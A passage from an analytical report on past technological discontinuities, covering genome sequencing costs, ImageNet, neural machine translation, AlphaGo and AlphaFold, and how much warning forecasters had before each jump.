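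One likely reason for the slowdown is that putting more fragments on a slide does not reduce every cost. The laboratory still has to prepare each sample, process the data and pay its overheads. The exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins, is a few percent of the sequence, yet according to Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, sequencing it has consistently cost between a third and a seventh as much as sequencing a whole genome. Some of that is the cost of isolating the exome, but the ratio suggests that other expenses became more important as reading DNA got cheaper. Competition may also have weakened, since Illumina soon dominated production and NHGRI stopped collecting data on 454 and SOLiD at the beginning of 2013.

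The kink is much weaker when cost is plotted against cumulative output, as in Wright's law, instead of time. Between 2001 and October 2007, the cost of a genome fell by about 40% with each doubling of the total number of bases the centres had produced. From then until January 2012, it fell by about 50% per doubling, and afterwards by about 41%. The years when the cost fell fastest were mostly years when output doubled quickly. However, this would have helped a forecaster only a little, since the centres had nearly fixed budgets and their output grew largely because sequencing became cheaper.

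The gains of 2008 to 2012 remained, but the lead over the extended Sanger trend eventually shrank. The cost of a genome was about twelve years ahead of that trend in 2012 and again in late 2015, after the X Ten sequencer came out. By May 2022, it was about eight years ahead.

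## Deep learning in image recognition and translation, 2012–2016

Neural networks overtook older methods in image recognition in 2012 and in machine translation between 2014 and 2016. A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through many layers of calculation that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs match known examples, so engineers don't have to specify what the network should look for.

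Neural networks overtook older methods with much less warning in image recognition than in translation. The first neural network to enter the main image recognition contest won it easily. In translation, researchers published neural scores clearly below those of the best older systems about a year before the networks took the lead.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, its creators ran an annual contest in which programs learned from about 1.2 million of these photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, so each program could give five answers. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong.

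*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists every team's result up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning score for 2015. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those error rates.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Halvings of the error | Photographs per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
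| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.91 | 28.0 |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 trained fairly simple classifiers on hand-designed descriptions of local image patterns. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, learned its own descriptions from the pixels. It had 60 million weights and ran on graphics processors.

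The runner-up in 2012, from the University of Tokyo, used the older approach and had an error rate of 26.2%. That was slightly worse than the previous year's winning score, so the old methods may have stalled. The comparison isn't exact, because the organisers changed some of the categories between years. This change doesn't affect AlexNet's 9.8-point lead over the runner-up, since both programs were scored on the same test.

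### A jump on one axis and a kink on another

On a graph of the raw error, AlexNet looks like a jump. The error fell by 9.4 points in 2012, about twice as much as in any later year. Afterwards it fell by an average of 4.3 points a year, compared with 2.4 before, so the graph also has a fairly mild kink.

On a logarithmic axis, the jump almost disappears. AlexNet cut the error by about 36%, slightly less than the average of about 40% a year over the next three years. The graph looks like two straight lines that meet in 2011, the second nearly six times as steep as the first.

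The graph bends even more for the inverse of the error, which is the number of photographs a program classifies per mistake. AlexNet raised this number by 2.2, less than the gain in any later year. The average yearly gain after AlexNet was 22 times the gain from 2010 to 2011, and the gains kept growing.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet's improvement equaled three years of progress at the previous rate when measured by the raw error rate, four years by its logarithm and six by its inverse. AI Impacts considers the last two scales more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three figures are below the project's ten-year threshold.

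As in the earlier worked example, an apparent jump may be only the first year of a steeper slope. Later results fit the steeper slope better on the logarithmic and inverse scales, but nobody could have known this in October 2012.

The old rate is also very uncertain. The contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so the trend is just the difference between two results. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.3% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been eleven years ahead of the trend on the raw scale instead of three. But the Xerox team that won in 2011 had used the old methods to cut its own error by 7.8 points in one year, from 33.6% when it came second in 2010. At that rate, AlexNet was about ten weeks ahead.

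The same uncertainty affects the kink. A sixfold change in slope is close to the eightfold change in the earlier scenario of a sudden new AI paradigm, but the slope before the change is based on a single year of progress. The faster improvement also didn't last, because the winning error was still 2.25% in 2017, which makes improvement from 2015 to 2017 less than half as fast as from 2012 to 2015.

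### Signs before 2012

Before 2012, neural networks had no ImageNet scores from which anyone could have extrapolated a crossover with older methods. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that no team entered a deep learning model in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. It also quotes the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who recalled that convolutional networks, the type to which AlexNet belongs, had been "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" until the 2012 contest.

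A forecaster could have found more evidence by looking at other tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* traces neural image classification back to LeNet, a 1998 network. In 2011, a group of convolutional networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA won a contest for recognising German traffic signs, making fewer errors than human volunteers. The result showed that the method could beat its rivals on real photographs, though traffic signs are much easier to classify than ImageNet images, since there were only 43 kinds and designers make them easy to tell apart.

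The evidence from speech recognition was stronger. In 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton reported that deep networks beat other methods at identifying speech sounds in TIMIT, a small standard collection of recordings. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft tested a deep network on telephone conversations. It got 18.5% of the words wrong, while a strong conventional system got 27.4% wrong.

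That is a cut of about a third. Someone who expected neural networks to cut ImageNet errors by the same proportion would have predicted a winning error of about 17.4% for 2012, one percentage point above AlexNet's. The match is partly luck, and the right comparison is easy to choose in hindsight. A forecaster who made the same prediction for translation in 2012 would have been at least two years early. Even so, the speech results gave an outsider reason to think neural networks might soon do well on other kinds of raw data.

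The warning time for image recognition is therefore zero on ImageNet itself, about a year counting from the traffic-sign contest, three years from TIMIT and fourteen from LeNet. The earlier results gave less information about when neural networks would overtake the older methods. LeNet showed that a neural network could classify images, but not how much data or computing power one would need to beat the older methods.

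### Phrase-based and neural translation

Before neural networks took over, most leading translation systems were statistical. A phrase-based system learned a large table of phrases and their translations from human-translated documents. To translate a new sentence, it divided the sentence into phrases, looked up candidates for each, and chose the combination with the highest total score. Separate components scored qualities such as how common a translation was and how natural the result sounded. Researchers made progress mainly by inventing new components, as Sennrich (2018) recalls in *Neural Machine Translation*. Related syntax-based systems also used grammatical structure.

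A neural system reads the whole sentence and writes the translation one word at a time, without a phrase table. It chooses each word based on the source sentence and the words it has already written. Early versions compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014, researchers added a mechanism called attention, which lets the network use different parts of the source as it writes each word.

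The usual measure of progress is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human translation. Scores are comparable only if researchers use the same test and prepare the text in the same way. The best English–French system of 2014 scored 37.0 or 35.8, depending on how researchers separated words from punctuation.

Sennrich's history of neural machine translation starts with a 1987 network with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom presented the first modern, purely neural system in 2013.

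### English to French: one known defect

*Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) collected the early neural scores on the English–French test from WMT, the field's main annual contest.

| System | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Best contest entry of 2014, not neural | 37.0 |
| One neural network with attention | 28.5 |
| Five neural networks combined | 34.8 |
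| Phrase-based system, with the five networks choosing among its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |
| Eight neural networks with Luong and colleagues' correction | 37.5 |

The first purely neural translation results were between 2 and 9 points behind the older methods. They came out at almost the same time and differed by more than 6 points, mostly because some teams averaged several networks and used larger vocabularies. A straight line through them would therefore not have given a useful date for when neural translation would overtake the older methods.

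Neural translation systems of the time could write only the 30,000 to 80,000 most common words and produced a placeholder for anything else. When Luong and colleagues sorted the test sentences by how rare their words were, they found that the five-network system already beat the contest winner on sentences made of common words. Its overall score was lower because it did badly on names and other rare words, which phrase tables handle well.

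Their fairly simple correction was to train the network to mark which source word each placeholder stood for. A separate program then looked that word up in a dictionary or copied it unchanged. This raised their best system's score from 35.6 to 37.5, half a point above the contest winner's. An attentive reader in autumn 2014 could have seen that neural translation needed only one fix to lead on this test.

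The date of this crossover is slightly uncertain because Luong and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2014, but the version with these comparisons also discusses work from 2015. The warning time was between one and two years if counted from Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's paper, and at most about a year, perhaps only weeks, if counted from the first comparable scores.

### English to German: from last to first in a year

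*Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016) compares English–German systems from successive years on the same set of sentences from 2013, so changes in the test can't explain the trend. All the systems came from the University of Edinburgh except the 2015 neural system, which came from Montreal. Sennrich's 2018 talk adds the score for 2017.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural | Best of the three |
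| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – | 20.3 |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – | 20.9 |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 | 26.0 |

In 2015, the neural system was 3.1 points behind the best older one. A year later, Edinburgh's neural system was 2.6 points ahead. If the gap changed at a steady rate, neural systems overtook the older ones about six months after the first score.

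The best result had been improving by 0.85 points a year, then rose by 2.7 points in one year. By AI Impacts' method, this put it about two years ahead of the old trend. The next year's gain was 1.3 points, so progress after the jump was perhaps one and a half times as fast as before, though a single year is very weak evidence for that.

The jump looks much bigger without the syntax-based systems, which Sennrich left out of the graph for his 2018 talk. Phrase-based scores had risen by only 0.25 points a year up to 2015. The neural system of 2016 was more than fourteen years ahead of that trend, enough for AI Impacts to list it as a jump. The smaller jump, measured with the syntax-based systems included, is the right one for the frontier curve.

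The neural gain in 2016 came from several improvements that arrived together. One was splitting rare words into pieces, which let a network write "indoor temperature" in German even if it had never seen the whole compound. Another was back-translation. Researchers had far more ordinary German text than German text with an English translation, so they used a second network to translate some of it into English and trained on the artificial pairs. On the 2015 contest's English–German test, a neural system scored 23.6 without this extra text and 26.5 with it, while a syntax-based system scored 24.4. Back-translation therefore decided which method was ahead on this test, and a forecaster with only the 2015 scores could not have known that someone would find it within months.

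### Different tests, different dates

The crossover also depended on the kind of text. *Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Cho and Manning, 2016) reports that a neural English–German system scored 30.85 at IWSLT 2015, a contest on translating TED talks, while the next best system scored 26.18. People also had to make 26% fewer corrections to the neural system's output. That same year, the Montreal system was still behind on Sennrich's news sentences.

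By the 2016 WMT contest, neural systems were also ahead on most news tests. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural systems first or tied for first in five of eight translation directions. Among entries trained only on the contest's own data, they were best or tied for best in seven of the eight. But a phrase-based system was still a joint winner for Finnish to English, where Edinburgh had not entered a neural system.

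Judges also scored fluency and accuracy of meaning separately. For translation into English from four languages, Edinburgh's neural systems beat a leading online service by 13% on fluency but by only 1% on meaning. They scored lower than the service on meaning for Romanian and Russian. A forecaster who cared about errors in contracts or medical instructions would therefore have put the crossover later than one who cared about readable text.

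Companies adopted the new method quickly. Google began switching its translation service in late 2016, and *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) also lists the software company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization among the early users. Forecasters of commercial translation therefore had up to two years' warning after neural systems overtook phrase-based ones in the laboratory on English–French. By 2018, phrase-based systems were often more than 10 BLEU points behind the best neural ones, according to *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18* (2018). The Cambridge team still improved its results slightly by combining the two kinds of system.

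### A crossover in data

Koehn and Knowles also measured the crossover by training data instead of by date. They trained phrase-based and neural systems to translate from English to Spanish, doubling the amount of text each time from 0.4 million words up to 386 million.

| Training text (English words) | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 14.7 |
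| 6 million | 22.2 | 18.2 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 31.1 |

When trained on very little text, the neural system was almost useless. It overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words. It needed between 96 and 193 million words to overtake a stronger phrase-based system that had also learned from 2 billion words of Spanish text.

This crossover would have been easy to predict. Between 3 and 6 million words, the neural system's deficit shrank from 6.5 points to 4. At that rate, it would close after another 1.6 doublings, at about 18 million words, which is close to what happened. Progress over time was much harder to extrapolate because new techniques arrived at irregular intervals.

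The experiment is limited as evidence about whether researchers could have predicted the change, because Koehn and Knowles used the neural designs of 2017. A researcher with the designs of 2013 would have found a crossover at a larger amount of data, or found none. But the experiment suggests how a laboratory could judge a new method's prospects before it overtakes the old one. If the new method gains more from each doubling of data, it may need only a larger training set to overtake its rival. This may also partly explain AlexNet's success, since ImageNet gave neural networks far more labelled photographs than earlier contests had.

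### How each case bears on the claim about warning

| Measurement | Image recognition (ImageNet) | English–French translation | English–German translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First published result on the test | 2012, 16.4% error | 2014, 28.5 to 34.8 BLEU | 2015, 18.9 BLEU |
| Gap to the state of the art | 9.4 points ahead | 2 to 9 points behind | 3.1 points behind |
| Date of crossover | 2012 | Late 2014 or 2015 | Between the 2015 and 2016 results |
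| Jump in years at the old rate | 3, 4 or 6 | Not measurable | About 2 |
| Slopes before and after | Error fell by 9% a year, then by 40% a year to 2015 | Not measurable | 0.85, then 1.3 points a year |

Image recognition is a fairly clear counterexample to Christiano's claim that people invest in a new method before it gets ahead. One of the six teams in the 2012 contest used deep learning. In 2013 there were 24 teams and the vast majority used it, so most of the effort came after deep learning had overtaken the older methods. Christiano could reply that six teams are not a large field, which is reasonable for the contest but harder to accept for computer vision as a whole, which had many researchers and commercial uses by 2012.

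Translation fits his argument much better. The new method started behind the old ones, researchers published its scores while it was behind, and several groups were working on it before it took the lead. But even counting from 2013, the warning was well under the three years in the optimistic version of his argument, and the scores were a poor guide to when the new method would win.

In a later forum discussion about new AI paradigms, one participant called neural translation the most recent great example of a very different technology replacing the best existing one. The participant attributed AI progress over the following decade mostly to many smaller improvements and larger training runs. They expected another replacement eventually, but thought it important that the last one was ten years old.

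The argument is a useful caution against treating 2012–2016 as typical, but it depends on how different a new method has to be to count as a replacement. People who regard the transformer as a replacement rather than an improvement would count a more recent case. A simpler reason such replacements became rare is that, after 2016, fewer important AI tasks still relied on systems built from hand-designed parts, like the one neural translation displaced. A decade without another example is therefore weaker evidence of how often something will displace deep learning itself.

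The successes of deep learning in image recognition and translation were not independent. Sutskever worked on both AlexNet and the early translation networks, and both relied on large training sets and graphics processors. By 2014, translation researchers had seen neural networks overtake older methods in speech recognition and then in image recognition, so the networks' mediocre first BLEU scores looked much more promising than they would have in 2011.

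## Go and protein structure prediction

In machine translation, several groups published scores for neural networks before the networks took the lead. In Go and protein structure prediction, most of the surprise came from one laboratory, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. Its AlphaFold won the hardest category of the main protein structure prediction contest in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won the next contest in 2020 by a far larger margin. Other researchers had already published neural-network results on both tasks, so outsiders had some evidence to work from.

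### Monte Carlo tree search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical Go position, compared with about 35 for chess. Chess programs look many moves ahead and use a formula to score the positions they reach. This method never worked well in Go, where it is very hard to judge who is winning an unfinished game.

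Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006, estimates the value of a position by sampling games from it. The program stores a tree of possible continuations and repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Follow moves down the tree, preferring those with good results so far but adding a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position.
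3. Play the rest of the game from there with quick, partly random moves.
4. Record the win or loss for every move along the path.

Promising moves collect more samples, so their estimates become more accurate.

The method also let Go programs make use of faster computers. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. After that, programs could use it to sample more games.

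Silver and colleagues rated Go programs in a tournament using the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. GnuGo, which used the older search methods, was rated 431. Crazy Stone, the best program before AlphaGo, used Monte Carlo tree search and was rated 1929. If GnuGo is a fair stand-in for the best programs of 2006, the top rating rose by about 166 points a year over the next nine years.

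This rate is rough because Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GnuGo on one. Human-scale ratings would not remove the uncertainty, because early programs seldom entered human tournaments (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

### From predicting moves to AlphaGo

Late in 2014, Go programmers became interested in convolutional networks, the type that had won the ImageNet contest. Researchers trained them to predict experts' moves. According to Silver and colleagues, the best accuracy published before their own was 44.4%, in a 2015 paper by Clark and Storkey. Another 2015 paper, by Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver, described a network that won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead. All four also worked on AlphaGo.

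An 11% win rate corresponds to a deficit of about 360 Elo points. That puts the network roughly 1,000 points behind Crazy Stone, so the new method started out much weaker than the old one.

AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with tree search. Its policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and predicted 57% of expert moves. The team improved a copy of this network by making it play earlier versions of itself. Playing without search, the copy beat the Go program Pachi in 85% of games. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and used them to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

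During the search, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the program has tried it. A move with a P of 0.4 starts with forty times the bonus of a move with a P of 0.01, and its bonus falls to the other's starting level only after 39 tries. The search therefore spends little time on moves an expert would ignore. AlphaGo scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quickly played game.

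Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and was rated 2890. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone started with four free moves. A larger version that ran on many machines was rated 3140. In October 2015 the larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, though Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

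At 166 points a year, the single-machine version was about six years ahead of Crazy Stone and the distributed version about seven. Both leads fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but they depend heavily on the old rate of progress. Progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, and at half the rate the larger jump would be over fourteen years. Measuring by handicap gives a smaller jump. Okun, reporting from a 2017 Go summit, quotes DeepMind's estimate that the AlphaGo of 2015 could give the earlier programs a four-stone handicap. Those programs had gained about ten ranks since GnuGo, and one stone is worth roughly one rank, so four stones is between three and four years of progress.

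### How much of the lead came from hardware

AlphaGo's computers were also much more powerful than its rivals'. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay written just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage argues that a fair comparison should adjust for hardware, data and effort. He points out that AlphaGo with one graphics processor was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone.

| Program | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
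| --- | --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone | None | 1929 |
| AlphaGo without either network | None | 1457 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 8 | 2416 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 2 | 2738 |
| AlphaGo | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 176 | 3140 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 280 | 3168 |

Brundage is right about one graphics processor, but adding a second raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points. With two, it was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, equal to five years of progress at the old rate. Going from 8 to 176 graphics processors, along with 25 times as many ordinary processors, added only 250 points. Data-centre-scale hardware therefore explains a fairly small part of AlphaGo's lead. But the method needed graphics processors, which Crazy Stone could not use, so the effects of the method and the hardware can't be fully separated.

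The table also gives a rough idea of how much an outsider could have foreseen. Researchers outside DeepMind already knew that networks could predict moves. With a move-prediction network but no value network, AlphaGo was 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone, about half of the single-machine lead. The other half depended on the value network. Earlier networks trained to judge positions had reached only a weak amateur standard on small boards.

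After 2015 AlphaGo improved while using less hardware. DeepMind (2017) reports that the version that beat Fan Hui used 176 graphics processors, while AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, used four of Google's specialised AI chips. Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. *truth from zero* (2017) gives Zero's rating as 5185. If that is on the same scale as AlphaGo's rating of 3140 two years earlier, AlphaGo gained about 1,000 points a year, six times the old rate. Ratings from games between closely related programs may exaggerate the gain, but it is hard to explain the results without a kink in the trend as well as a jump.

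### What forecasters expected of Go

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a program able to beat top players was about ten years away. His forecast fit the old trend but failed because the slope changed. At the old rate of 166 points a year, Crazy Stone would have needed between nine and ten years to reach Lee Sedol's level, which Brundage puts at around 3500.

Others expected success sooner. About a year before AlphaGo's announcement, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, when computers would become superhuman at Go. Bowling said within five years. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs and predicted 2015, a year too early. The trend then slowed down, and his forecast came close because a different method made up for the slowdown. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably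 have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015.

Other programs were improving quickly too. Facebook's darkforest, which used neural networks, gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan on a popular Go server. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan, whereas Crazy Stone's best rank had been 6 dan. Without DeepMind, the public frontier would probably still have started rising faster in 2016, but with a smaller jump or none.

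### How CASP measures progress

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can be slow, so researchers have long tried to predict it from its amino acid sequence.

Researchers test methods for predicting protein structures in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that every two years the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished, and entrants usually have three weeks to submit their predictions. The hardest proteins, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable relatives among known structures. According to CASP, nearly 100 groups submitted more than 67,000 models in the 2020 round.

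The main score is GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as the average of the percentages of the chain's central carbon atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If the four percentages are 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the score is 70.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in 2018 with his own method, gives a rough guide to the scores. Random predictions score about 20, predictions with a roughly correct overall shape score about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape score about 70. Predictions score above 90 only when the small details are also right.

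| Contest | Best results |
| --- | --- |
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost no progress on the hardest targets |
| 2014 | Slight progress |
| 2016 | About 40 on the hardest targets |
| 2018 | About 58 on the hardest targets |
| 2020 | Median of 92.4 on all targets |

The scores for 2016 and 2018 are one blogger's reading of AlQuraishi's graph (automatic-ally, 2018, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*). The 2020 score is not strictly comparable because it includes easier targets. On the difficult targets, 86% of AlphaFold 2's models scored above 70.

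### Neural networks before AlphaFold

The long stagnation in protein structure prediction ended when researchers learned to infer a protein's structure from evolutionary evidence. Two amino acids that are far apart on the chain may touch once the protein folds. If one of them mutates, a matching mutation in the other may preserve the fit, so the two tend to change together. A program can compare the sequences of many related proteins, find the pairs that change together, and infer which amino acids are in contact. A second program then looks for a shape with those contacts.

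Neural networks made the contact predictions more accurate. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) traces this use of deep learning to the 2012 contest. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group used a deep convolutional network to analyze all the pairs of amino acids in a protein together. AlQuraishi considers this the closest thing the field had to an ImageNet moment, because it was the first time deep learning had made a real difference to structure prediction.

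The next step was to predict the distance between two amino acids instead of just whether they were in contact. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* lists three entrants that did this in 2018: AlphaFold, Xu's program and DMPfold. Xu had posted a paper on his version weeks before the results came out, and some competitors expected him to win.

AlphaFold went further than Xu's program, which kept only the most likely distance for each pair, by using the probabilities its network predicted across the whole range of distances. DeepMind's team turned these probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest when the distances in the protein best matched the predictions, then adjusted the protein's shape step by step to reduce it. They found halfway through the contest that this simple procedure was enough.

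### AlQuraishi's estimate for 2018

Just after the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that AlphaFold's advance was "two CASPs in one". The best score on the hardest targets had risen by about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly that average.

At the recent rate, a gain of 1.8 steps would have taken 3.6 years. It took two years, so the jump was 1.6 years.

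AlQuraishi warns that this rate is based on only a few contests. Progress averaged over the 14 years to 2016, which include the flat decade before 2012, was less than a third as fast. Against that average, the same result is a jump of more than ten years, enough for AI Impacts to list it. The shorter baseline is more useful to a forecaster because the old rate had already changed by 2016.

Part of the surprise came from groups working separately. Zhang's program folded the chain with a sophisticated method but still relied on contacts. Xu's used distances but folded the chain in a simpler way. AlQuraishi observes that the groups worked "largely in secrecy and competitively", so nobody had combined their advances. He thinks the combined gain might otherwise have appeared in 2020.

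### AlphaFold 2

AlQuraishi then expected the best programs to get overall shapes right by about 2022, and most of the details right only in the late 2020s. He doubted that AlphaFold's pace would continue, writing that "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". In effect, he read 2018 as a jump that would not lastingly change the rate of progress.

AlphaFold 2's median score of 92.4 in 2020 reached the second of those milestones several years early. It produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets, compared with about a third of targets for the first AlphaFold. CASP's organisers concluded in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* that these models were close enough to laboratory structures to consider the long-standing prediction problem solved for single proteins. That conclusion doesn't cover large complexes of several proteins or how a protein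 folds.

The rest of the field stayed near the older trend. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's typical error was already 1.6 ångströms, but he judged the next-best group to be roughly on course for 4 by 2022.

AlphaFold 2 also differed in design from the 2018 program, AlphaFold, which had worked from a statistical summary of the related sequences. AlphaFold 2 processed the sequences themselves and repeatedly adjusted how much weight it gave each one as its prediction improved. The team also trained the whole system to produce an accurate final shape, instead of training one part to predict distances and using a separate part for the folding.

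### What happens between two contests

When a contest is held every two years, a kink can look like a pair of jumps. Automatic-ally's two scores and AlQuraishi's ratio imply that the best result had been rising by 5 points a year. If it stood at 40 in 2016, kept rising at that rate for sixteen months, and then rose by 17 points a year, it would reach 58 in 2018 and 92 in 2020, almost exactly the scores in the table.

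In this example the level never jumps. But by AI Impacts' method, which compares results with the old rate of progress, the 2018 result is 1.6 years ahead of the trend and the 2020 result is nearly five years ahead. Monthly tests would have shown a kink in late 2017, followed by a steep line.

The exact figures are not very reliable. The best score given for 2012 is 20, no better than random predictions. The real score was probably higher, which would make the old rate slower than 5 points a year. The 2020 score would also be lower if it covered only the hardest targets. A kink can explain the record, but so could a sudden improvement in DeepMind's programs.

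More frequent tests already existed, such as CAMEO, which *Predictive and Experimental Approaches for Elucidating Protein–Protein Interactions and Quaternary Structures* describes as continuous and automatic. But CAMEO could test only programs that ran as online servers, and AlQuraishi reported in 2018 that DeepMind was unlikely to offer a server soon. The developers of a private program can choose how long to wait between public measurements.

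AlphaGo's record has a similar gap between late 2014, when the network was rated roughly 935 Elo, and October 2015, when the distributed version was rated 3140. A straight line between the two ratings passes Crazy Stone's in spring 2015, eight or nine months before the announcement. Progress was probably less even, since the first network had no search. Still, a forecaster inside DeepMind could have watched much of the improvement that outsiders saw as a single jump.

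### How much warning there was

| Measurement | Go | Proteins, AlphaFold (2018) | Proteins, AlphaFold 2 (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First published result | Late 2014, a network without search | 2012 for deep learning; 2018 for AlphaFold | 2020 |
| Gap to the state of the art | About 1,000 Elo points behind | Unknown in 2012; AlphaFold ahead by one normal step | Far ahead |
| Date of crossover | 2015 in private, January 2016 in public | 2016 for neural contact prediction; 2018 for AlphaFold | Between 2018 and 2020 in private, 2020 in public |
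| Jump in years at the old rate | About 4 to 7 | 1.6, or over 10 with the flat decade | Very roughly 5 |
| Slopes before and after | 166, then about 1,000 Elo points a year | 5 points a year, then 9 from 2016 to 2018 | 9 points a year, then up to 17 |

Go is weak evidence against Christiano's claim about large fields. Fifteen to twenty people built AlphaGo, while Brundage estimates that one or two worked on Facebook's program. Few others were spending heavily on the task, so a jump was to be expected by Christiano's own standard. The new method was also far behind the old ones when it first appeared in public, and outsiders had slightly more than a year's warning. But they had no series of scores, only a few results from networks without search, and no published measurement of how much a value network would add.

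The 2018 protein result fits the claim even better. Neural contact prediction had been public for six years, and several groups had independently started predicting distances. Someone who followed contact accuracy as well as the final scores would have had reason to expect fast progress. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* attributes the improvement in predicted structures during those years directly to better maps of contacts and distances.

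AlphaFold 2 is much harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. Nearly 100 groups entered the contest, which makes protein prediction a large field by most standards, and they were already investing in deep learning. Yet the winning program had no earlier public record and was far ahead when it first appeared. Christiano makes an exception for large private projects, and it applies here, since DeepMind's staff could measure each version as they built it. But he also expected surprises of this kind to shrink as fields grew, and the second surprise was larger than the first.

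The exception also makes the claim less useful to outsiders. DeepMind described its 2018 method well enough for other groups to start reproducing it immediately. But AlphaFold 2 relied on different ideas, so even a complete description of the 2018 method would not have supported an extrapolation to a score of 92. The best available clue was that a well-funded team had progressed almost twice as fast as the field and was still working on the problem. AlQuraishi knew this and understood the methods in detail, but still expected the last stage to take about five times as long as it did.

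## From recurrent networks to transformers

In the English–Spanish translation experiment, small training runs were enough to predict how much text the neural system would need to overtake its rival. Researchers can look for a similar crossover as they increase computation, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The main example is the transformer, which replaced recurrent networks in language modelling after 2017.

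### Recurrent networks and transformers

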